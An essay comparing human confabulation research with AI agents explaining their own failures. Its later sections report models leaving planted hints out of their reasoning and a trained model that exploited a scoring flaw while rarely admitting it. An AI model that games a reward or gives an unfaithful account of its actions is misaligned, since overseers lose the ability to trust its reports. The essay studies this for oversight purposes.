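# What Human Confabulation Research Predicts About AI Agents Explaining Their Own Failures

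## What confabulation is, and what an AI agent has to go on when it explains itself

Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that a person gives without any intent to deceive. Neurologists first described it more than a century ago in patients with severe memory loss. Psychologists later reported milder forms in healthy people explaining their own choices, and researchers now ask how far the idea applies to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, and the people who run them tend to ask the agent what went wrong. Its reply is a retrospective account, meaning a statement made afterward about what it did and why.

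Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and the agent refunds an order that isn't refundable under the shop's rules. When the manager asks why, the agent answers that the customer had described a damaged parcel, that it gave too much weight to the customer's distress, and that checking the return date first would have prevented the error. This explanation is plausible, but it could be wrong about what caused the refund. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), a paper on tracing what drives agents' decisions, describes a refund agent that bypassed the normal business rules because it had over-generalised from a stored memory of praise for earlier refunds. An agent in that position could give the manager the same explanation.

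The agent's reply gives three answers: what it did, why it did it, and what would have prevented the refund. The manager can check the first against a log that the surrounding software keeps and the agent does not write. The log shows, for example, whether the agent opened the order before it paid. It lists actions without their causes, so it can't confirm the second answer. The third is about a run that never happened, and the direct way to test it is to make the change and run the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this in its title. An agent may be right about its actions, wrong about the cause, and right about the remedy by luck, so a match with the log doesn't show that its other two answers are right.

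### Confabulation in the clinic

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe loss of memory that follows thiamine deficiency, usually in heavy drinkers, and leaves other abilities largely intact. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s. C said that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there two days. He told staff that his brother had moved abroad and that the two had not met for years, but his brother was visiting every week. Several of his statements had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, which would have been right thirty years earlier. His IQ was 90, compared with an estimated 101 before the illness, so a general loss of intelligence does not explain the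 errors.

Clinicians now distinguish spontaneous confabulation, which patients volunteer, from provoked confabulation, which is prompted by a question. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review, traces the distinction to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 wrote of a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Provoked confabulation is the closer parallel to an agent's account of its failure, because that account is also a reply to a question. One patient shows how this kind of confabulation can develop under questioning. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, recounts the case of Henry, who had frontal lobe damage and said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he then came to have four children, he said he had adopted them, which was also false. The follow-up question could have exposed his first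 error, but it prompted a second one that supported the first.

Most confabulations are plausible, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, and an observer who does not know the patient's life cannot tell them from true memories. A patient called MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist did not suspect anything.

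Denial of paralysis comes closer still to the case of a failed task. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named it anosognosia in 1914. Patients paralysed on one side after a stroke say they can move that side, and some who have just failed to raise an arm say they raised it. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, put its prevalence at 15% to 54.1%, depending on how clinicians test for it. They add that the same patient may answer correctly and then lapse moments later. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, report that Babinski concluded his patients were not pretending. Confrontation can make the rationalisations more elaborate. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes patients who missed all the targets on the left of a page. When examiners asked how that could happen, they gave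 reasons that people would readily accept from a healthy person, such as "I was tired" or "This task was boring".

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to lost sensation, others to a faulty comparison between intended and actual movement, and others to emotional self-protection. Langer and Bogousslavsky think several mechanisms probably work together. Clinical research therefore describes a group of failures that look alike from outside, but no single mechanism to look for in a machine.

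### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Doctors usually have to guess what produced a Korsakoff or stroke patient's false answer. Experimenters working with split-brain patients did not have to guess, because they supplied the cause of the behaviour and knew which half of the brain had received it.

Surgeons treat some severe epilepsies by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people speech depends on the left hemisphere. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could therefore show a picture to only one hemisphere of these patients by flashing it to one side for about 250 milliseconds, too briefly for the patient to look towards it. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts the history of this research.

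*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), which Gazzaniga co-wrote, describes the best-known test. The experimenter showed a picture of a chicken claw to the patient's left hemisphere and a picture of a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken. His left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, chose a shovel, which fits the snow. The experimenter asked him why he had picked each one. His speech depended on the left hemisphere, which had information about the claw but none about the snow. He could have accurately said that he knew why he had chosen the chicken but had no idea why he had chosen the shovel. Instead, he answered that this was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken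 shed".

Half of that answer is correct, and the wrong half sounds no different. The patient could have put the wrong half together from the claw, the shovel in plain view and everyday knowledge about chickens. Other trials went the same way. When the right hemisphere of a patient called P.S. read the command "stand up", he stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Marinsek and colleagues report a similar trial in which the patient said he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

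Gazzaniga called the process behind these answers the interpreter, by which he meant the left hemisphere's tendency to explain whatever the person has just done using whatever information has reached it. LeDoux and colleagues recall that the early researchers explained this tendency with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, on which an action one did not initiate is unsettling and a reason for it brings relief. Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere produces explanations while the right detects conflicts and rejects bad explanations. They cite a study of 64 patients with denial of paralysis, in which only those with right-hemisphere damage went on overestimating their ability at a task they had just failed. On this proposal, a confabulation lasts only if the left hemisphere lacks information about the real cause and the right fails to reject the false explanation,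 though they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed in places.

Later work suggests that the two halves of a split brain are not completely cut off from each other. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers with differing views, collects results in which patients report the presence and position of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, with either hand and in speech. A patient who said in an early study that he saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that he could not identify what was there. Perception looks more divided than action does. The hemispheres might still communicate through nerve pathways below the cortex, through each hemisphere's partial control of the arm on its own side, or through cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere signals the other with a tiny movement of the eyes or face. The review concludes that there is too little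 evidence to decide whether such a patient has one mind or two. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of the patient DDC, automatic processing seemed split while deliberate processing seemed unified.

Very little intact tissue is also enough to keep the hemispheres connected. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on four patients. The three whose corpus callosum had been completely cut showed the classic disconnection. The fourth, who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back, showed no disconnection on any test, including those of touch and language.

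Most of these disputes don't affect the shovel example. It depends only on the man not knowing what the picture on his left had shown, not on his having two minds. Being able to say that something flashed on the left wouldn't tell him it was a snow scene. The disputes do weaken any claim about how often this happens, since the whole literature rests on a small group of patients who differ among themselves. The test shows that a person can sincerely and fluently explain an act without access to its cause, but it doesn't measure how often healthy people do this. The classic evidence for healthy people is Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson's study of shoppers, who chose goods largely because of their position but credited the goods' qualities.

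### Lies, hallucinations and true confabulations

Henry believed his answers, so he wasn't lying. As Bortolotti points out, someone who reports what they know to be untrue is deceiving, not confabulating. The two are harder to tell apart in an agent, because the difference depends on whether the model had the true cause available and withheld it, and the reply may be worded the same either way.

Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti thinks it can be true, because what makes it a confabulation is that the speaker lacks the relevant evidence, and a speaker without evidence can still be right by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the fault lies in how the memory was caused. A genuine memory depends on an earlier representation of the past, so a different representation would have led to a different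 memory. A confabulated memory doesn't depend on an earlier representation in this way, even when it happens to be true.

Bernecker's version is the most useful one for agents because it suggests testing an account by varying the real cause and checking whether the account changes with it. Suppose the refund agent attributes the refund to the customer's distress in runs where the memory of praise drove it, and does so equally often in runs where no such memory existed. Its account then does not track the memory. For its explanations to be faithful, the agent has to name what actually drove its behaviour in more than a single run.

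A model's invention of facts is usually called hallucination. The stock example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Sarkar (2024) recalls in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had assured them that they were. A confabulated reason can pass every check that catches a hallucination. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), language models had to explain another program's actions in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19. They cited correct figures but presented the mistakes as caution about cost or as following the forecast. The sample is small, and the models are old and were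 explaining another system's behaviour rather than their own. But the result shows that an explanation can pass a check for factual errors and still be bad.

### What the model draws on

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write an agent as a sum: a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the task. The model by itself has no memory from one call to the next. The harness hands it everything as text, and this text is the context: all the text a model has in front of it when it produces its next words.

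*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the agent's loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent takes in an observation *x*ₜ, updates its history, *h*ₜ = *u*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), and uses its policy π to select an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment then changes, and the loop repeats with a new observation. In this notation, the manager's question is the next observation, and the agent's explanation is another output of the same policy, produced without a separate mechanism for inspecting the earlier step.

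When the manager asks the agent for an explanation, the harness assembles the context: the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, perhaps the agent's reasoning trace (the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts), and finally the manager's question. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes sets of numbers for each token at each layer. It stores some of these numbers, the keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again, as *Cartridges* (2025) explains. This reading phase is called prefill. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends, through the cache, on all the tokens before it.

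The reply can therefore draw on the visible text, the activations (the internal numbers) that the model computed for that text, and general knowledge from training. The visible text is the easiest of these to examine, because the manager could read it too.

An agent's activations might give it information that its manager lacks. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), models read a prompt in which one field settled a decision, and while still reading they stored the conclusion at a few later tokens. Transplanting the eight most influential of these positions transferred 74 to 79 per cent of the decision, compared with at most 3.5 per cent for eight random positions. When the experimenters planted the stored conclusion for the opposite decision, the model followed it, even though it contradicted the text still in context. The cached activations can therefore hold a conclusion that the text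 does not state, and somebody who reads the whole context may still misjudge what drove a decision.

Sarkar (2024) argued that an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", and that it cannot reflect the process behind the earlier output if the model has no access to information about that process. The reasoning is sound, but a model that still has its earlier activations does have access to some of that information. A briefing text included in the prompts in *Latent Introspection* (2026) makes this objection, stating that the cache makes earlier activations directly available to later computation. It remains to be shown that a model uses them when someone asks it why it did something. One way to find out is to inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Some of the history is lost in any case, because models commonly pick each token partly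 at random from several candidates, and the cache keeps the chosen token but no record of the random draw.

General knowledge fills in whatever the other two sources do not supply. Training text is full of incident reports, apologies and post-mortems, from which a model has learned how refund errors usually happen and how an apologetic employee explains them. Everything in the imagined reply to the manager could have come from this knowledge and the visible text, so another model, or the manager herself, could have written it. Such a reply does not show privileged access, which is knowledge about oneself that an equally informed observer could not work out.

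One could object that this asks too much. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification, not a trace of the mechanism, and that speakers can no more observe the workings of their own brains than a model can observe its own computation. That seems right for a question of geography or law, but it fits a failure less well, because the manager wants to change something and has to know what. She doesn't need a list of activations. "I had a note praising me for an earlier refund" would give her both a reason in plain words and the cause.

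How much an agent can get right when it explains itself depends on how much of the cause it can observe. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) defines an observability gap as 1 − I(O; C) / H(C), where H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes C and I(O; C) is the part of it that the observable signals O remove. At a gap of 0 the signals determine the causes, and at 1 they give no information about them. In experiments on compiler optimisation, where little of the cause was visible, models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations. In tuning training settings, where more was visible, the explanations did better than the actions by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both domains. Although only two were tested, and the 95% interval for the 61-point swing between them runs from 33 to 91 points, the results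 clearly show that an explanation can be fluent without being correct.

### What can go missing before anyone asks

All three sources are present only if the same model answers with its full history in its context. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so when the same model rereads exactly the same text, it computes the same keys and values again, apart from small numerical differences. A pause therefore does no harm unless the text or the model changes.

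Some harnesses remove the reasoning trace once a step is finished. The agent then loses the text in which it weighed its options, as well as the original activations for the refund call, which reflected that text. When the model reads the shortened history, it computes new activations for the call as if no deliberation had come before it. This leaves it in roughly the position of the patient who could see the shovel but had no information about the snow.

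When the history of a long task outgrows the context, the harness may replace the early steps with a summary written by a model. That summary is itself a retrospective account, and it leaves out whatever the model considered unimportant. A summary of a refund case, for example, would probably omit a remark of praise in the agent's stored notes. If that remark was the cause, the agent can't recover it from the context when it later explains itself. Any mistake in the summary stays in the context, and the agent will reason from it as Henry reasoned from his four months of marriage.

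Sometimes another model takes over the session because the operator has upgraded or sends easy questions to a cheaper system. The new model computes its own activations for text it did not write, so it is in the position of an outside reader. It will probably still use "I" when it explains the refund, and the manager may have no sign that a different model is answering.

### Where the comparison with people holds

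The analogy holds in a narrow but important respect. In both cases, a fluent speaker may lack access to the cause of an act, may fill the gap with what usually causes such acts, and may sound no different when doing so. This lets us predict what form an agent's errors will take, but not how often they will occur, and the reasons behind them may differ. A stroke patient may be protecting himself from unbearable news, and a split-brain patient may be relieving dissonance, but we don't have to assume either motive in an agent. Chacón Sartori suggests a simpler cause, which is that training rewards text that people find compelling, and this can include unlikely explanations.

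An agent's memory also differs from a person's. C remembered real events but misplaced them in time by thirty years. An agent has no biological memory to decay or be rebuilt. Each part of its history is in the context word for word, replaced by a summary, or absent.

The largest differences make an agent easier to investigate than a patient. C's doctors needed other people to tell them that his brother came every week, and the radiologist had nothing to check MG's story against. An agent's manager has the log, so she can easily catch a false statement about what the agent did. She can also run the same morning again with one thing changed, which no clinician can do. For example, she can delete the note of praise, leave everything else alone, and see whether the refund still goes through. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* cites work by Atil and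 colleagues on models that vary from run to run even under settings meant to be deterministic, so she has to compare rates over many runs rather than rely on one. Those runs cost money and require a copy of the original state, which is not always available.

An easier kind of evidence to collect is a prior commitment, which is a plan, prediction, decision or reason that the agent recorded before the action it concerns. Suppose the refund agent had written, before it paid, "I will check the return date and then decide." The manager could compare that line with the log and see that the check never took place. The later complaint could not have influenced the line, because the agent wrote it first. But a reason recorded in advance can still be wrong. The agent might have written beforehand that it was refunding the order because the parcel was damaged, when the memory of praise caused both the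 statement and the refund.

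## Naming a plausible cause when the real one is hidden

An experimenter must already know the true cause of an action to tell whether somebody has named it. Gazzaniga knew it because he had shown the patient the picture. In studies of healthy people, experimenters randomly assign participants to two groups, give only one group something that might influence a choice, and compare how the groups behave. If the groups differ reliably, it caused the difference. The experimenters then ask people for their reasons and check whether they mention it.

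The manager can turn her reruns of the refund case, with and without the note of praise, into an experiment of this kind by asking the agent after each refund why it paid. Suppose the agent pays in 60 of 100 runs with the note and in 40 of 100 without it. The note matters, but she can't tell from the comparison which refunds depended on it. About 40 of the 60 would probably have been paid anyway, and in those runs an agent that doesn't mention the note may be explaining its decision correctly. Much of the argument about the human experiments is about this same problem.

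### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gathered evidence of this kind from earlier experiments and added a series of small new ones. In the most famous, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the ones further to the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) gives the shares from left to right as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, citing a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also chose the rightmost too often. Nisbett and Wilson found the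 effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of the target answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. On these averages, about half of the students who gave a target answer after a cue would have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for many of them.

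When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports with an awareness ratio, the number of students who reported an influence divided by the estimated number the cue had influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target answer from the number of cued students who did. For example, if 20 of 100 cued students and 10 of 100 uncued students say "Tide", the estimate is 10. If five students report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the cue is likely to have affected. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the estimate is a difference between two small counts.

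In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a hint to a puzzle without telling them it was a hint. They had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. One solution is to fix a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered around the room and casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, and most said the idea had just come to them. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord didn't help anyone solve the puzzle. He showed some people this useless hint first and the useful one later. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

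People also look to their own history for explanations. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. Those who believed the pill caused palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for what the shocks made them feel. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought that many people would react that way, but that they had not.

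People also make the opposite error and credit something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor while people watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

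Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these figures don't measure how often people misjudge their reasons in daily life. They add that their own guesses about which details would matter were no better than their participants'.

### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they did something, they judge which of the things around them could plausibly have caused it, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. They base this judgment on theories of cause and effect that they share with other people. On this account, a woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests has asked herself why people enjoy parties. She uses her private knowledge only to check that her worst enemies weren't there. Some causal theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light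 has changed. Others are common assumptions about motives, or patterns that people believe they have noticed in themselves. These theories are often correct, but people give the wrong reason when they apply a reasonable theory to a case where something else caused the action.

If this is right, people who were never in the experiment should give the same reasons and make the same mistakes. Bibb Latané and John Darley found this in their studies of bystanders. Participants who overheard what sounded like a seizure in another room were less likely to help when more people overheard it, but they persistently denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

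Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea more directly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, or was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect their liking for her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

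| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers correctly reported what affected their ratings of intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little relation to the true effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation.

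Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies, and that a reanalysis of the applicant study gave clear evidence that people do have access to their mental processes. They also thought Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that no evidence could refute it.

The correlations in the table compare group averages, which makes them limited evidence about individuals. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee. Averaging also hides self-knowledge that an observer would lack. If attractive applicants annoy one reader and she says so, no observer could have guessed it, but her report disappears into the average. Each correlation also rests on only five points, one for each detail in the file, so it has to exceed about .88 before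 it differs reliably from zero. The correlation for intelligence is well above that, but the low values for the other ratings are compatible with anything from no accuracy to a good deal of it.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the comparison with observers confounded. If the theory that participants and observers share happens to be true, a participant with perfect access to her reasons and another with none would both agree with the observers. Adair and Spinner also thought that demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects of them, could explain much of the data. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly conceded that shoppers in the stocking study might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

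The interviewer may also have asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people look along a row from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items. A shopper who thought "the last pair is as good as any" could report that rule truthfully and still deny that position had influenced her. Other studies make position look even less like a single cause, and it seems unfair to expect a shopper to name a cause that researchers have not identified. In American supermarkets, shoppers facing four rows of an identical product took 71% of their items from the middle two. In Japanese supermarkets, Nakajima and colleagues found a modest preference for the right, which they suspect is related to the hand people use. In an earlier experiment with a mock shop, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm determined which hand participants used. Those using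 the right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those using the left hand took 63% from the far left.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make a broader complaint of this kind. They reviewed several areas of research and concluded that weak tests of awareness had led psychologists to exaggerate the power of unconscious influences. A good test asks about the information that actually drove the choice, soon after the choice is made, and in a way that picks up partial knowledge. Asking shoppers about position arguably fails the first requirement. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, goes further and argues that psychologists have mistaken what introspection is about. On this view, people introspect the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. That may defend introspection against the stocking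 study, but it doesn't help the refund agent's manager, who wants to know the cause.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but they are less of a problem for the more modest claim that people often overlook a demonstrated influence and give a stock reason instead. Maier's useless hint is particularly hard to explain away, because people named a specific cause that had not helped anyone. Researchers have also kept the principle behind the comparison with observers. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper about whether training could improve introspection, accepts that more accurate reports wouldn't be enough to show greater access, because people might have become better at inferring their reasons.

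### Planting hints in a language model's prompt

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. If agents explain themselves from general knowledge, they should follow the same pattern. An agent that deletes a folder because the user told it to will correctly say so, but one that deletes it because of the order in which two folders were listed will probably cite the folder's age or size. A second model that reads only a short description of the task should give much the same reasons as the agent. Agents would also sometimes credit a sensible-looking instruction that made no difference.

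Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing cues to prompts that asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step and then answer multiple-choice questions. In one version of the experiment, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user mentioned which answer they favoured. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer in line with the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

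One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, the model answered that the sentence was plausible because the phrase refers to the 18-yard box in soccer. When the cue favoured the other answer, the model wrote that the phrase wasn't common in soccer and probably came from American football or golf. Both explanations read like ordinary reasoning about sport, and neither mentions the prompt's layout.

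In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write long reasoning traces. They asked each question with and without a hint, then examined the cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion. Others presented the answer as improperly obtained, for example through unauthorised access to a system. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

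Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles an agent cheating. The researchers trained a model in six environments where it could earn full marks by exploiting a flaw they had planted in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2% of its traces.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are historical. Because the two hint studies also used different prompts and scoring methods, the rise from one admission in 426 to 25 or 39 per cent doesn't measure progress.

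The experiments also don't show why the model left out the hint. The hint was in its context the whole time, just as the word pairs were in the students' memories, so the model didn't lack the information. It may have failed to connect the hint with its answer and given an ordinary reason instead, which would be confabulation. Or it may have learned in training that a good answer doesn't cite a leaked answer key, and so left out something it could have reported. Even when a model admits using the hint, it may only be guessing, as an outside reader could after seeing the hint and the answer.

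In both hint studies, the models wrote their reasons before their answers, and the cue that changed the answer also changed the reasoning. This weakens the case for relying on explanations recorded in advance. A cue that changes the refund agent's decision could likewise change the note about a damaged parcel that it writes beforehand.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

By planting a hint, experimenters can learn what changed a model's answer, but they learn little about the computation between the hint and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined that computation. They approximated a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more readable components and traced how those components influenced one another as it answered. They then checked some of their findings by intervening on the model itself.

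One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The model worked along two paths at once. On one, it estimated that the result was somewhere in the low nineties. On the other, it found the final digit using something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

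The method the model described is valid and gives the right answer, so checking the sum would not reveal that the model had used a different one. The researchers point out that a model learns to add because doing so helps it predict the results of sums, but learns to describe addition from text written by people who carry the one. This is very close to Nisbett and Wilson's shared theory of causes, except that here the researchers could compare the theory with the mechanism.

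The example concerns one small operation in a model from 2024, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens in the network. The question "How did you get that?" was also ambiguous. It can be a request to show how the sum works, and the schoolbook method answers that well. An engineer who asks an agent the same question after a failure usually wants to know how the agent actually produced the result.

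### Confessing to a stereotype

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested more recent models on their explanations of wrong guesses. Three community college students, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, had written short answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest had joked about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match each answer to its writer. With no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and DeepSeek V4 got 23%, while random guessing would get 33%. DeepSeek V4's average confidence was 88%, compared with 67% for Claude Fable 5.

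In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true authors and asked the model what had led to its guesses, right or wrong. Models blamed the texts or the set-up in only four sessions. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most likely to mention stereotyping, using a form of the word in 68 of its 114 explanations, for example when it admitted treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. It opened 108 of the explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't reflect the quality of its judgement.

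The contrast depends on one model. GPT-4o, included as an older comparison, was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but mentioned stereotyping in only two of 114 explanations. Grok 4.5 performed at chance and mentioned it in five of 113. A weak model may mention stereotyping constantly or almost never. Lee counted the word wherever it appeared, without checking whether the explanation attributed stereotyping to the model itself, and a model that had guessed correctly had less error to explain. We also can't tell from three short texts on one topic how common any of this is.

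DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may have been correct. In the condition without background information, it attributed the teenager's answer to one of the two adults in 38 of 42 sessions, as one would expect if it treated formal writing as a sign of age. But when it explained itself, it had the three texts, its own guesses and the true ages, and anyone with that information could have made the same diagnosis. Its account resembles the readers' reports about intelligence in the applicant study, which were accurate but did not show that the readers had special access to their own reasoning.

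Another part of the study better supports Lee's conclusion. In some sessions, the prompt included a reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. This reminder addressed the mistake that DeepSeek V4 repeatedly reported making. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek V4 scored 18% with it and 23% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model can apparently describe its mistake fluently afterwards and still make it when the prompt includes a warning.

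The study also contains most of what is needed to repeat the stocking experiment. When the prompt said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent. A neutral description of the texts as a written survey had no such effect. The label was therefore a planted cause with a clear effect on a 2026 model, and Lee asked the model for its reasons afterwards. She counted stereotyping, blame and thanks, but not how often the model named the label as an influence. She has released the raw outputs, so somebody could still count this.

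### Explaining another system's mistakes

The models that justified 80 to 95% of another program's wrong actions (20 cases per model) were in the position of the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's scheme. The program in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* was a planner that raised or lowered electricity generation using German demand data. An action counted as wrong if it went in the opposite direction to the next change in demand while the planner's next-best option went the right way. The language model explained an action it had not chosen. It received the planner's estimates of demand, the forecast and the direction of the action, but not the scores the planner used to rank its options, so it had to infer a reason from the outside, as someone reading about an experiment does.

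The wording of the request probably raised the rate. The prompt asked why the planner had chosen the action, which presupposes that it had a reason, and told the model to concentrate on practical implications and leave out the maths. The researchers didn't try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data, and they acknowledge that a critic could say the model was only following instructions. The 95% interval for 16 out of 20 is also wide, from 58 to 92 per cent. Still, an engineer who asks an agent "why did you delete that?" also presupposes a reason, and the question is likely to push the agent towards a justification in the same way.

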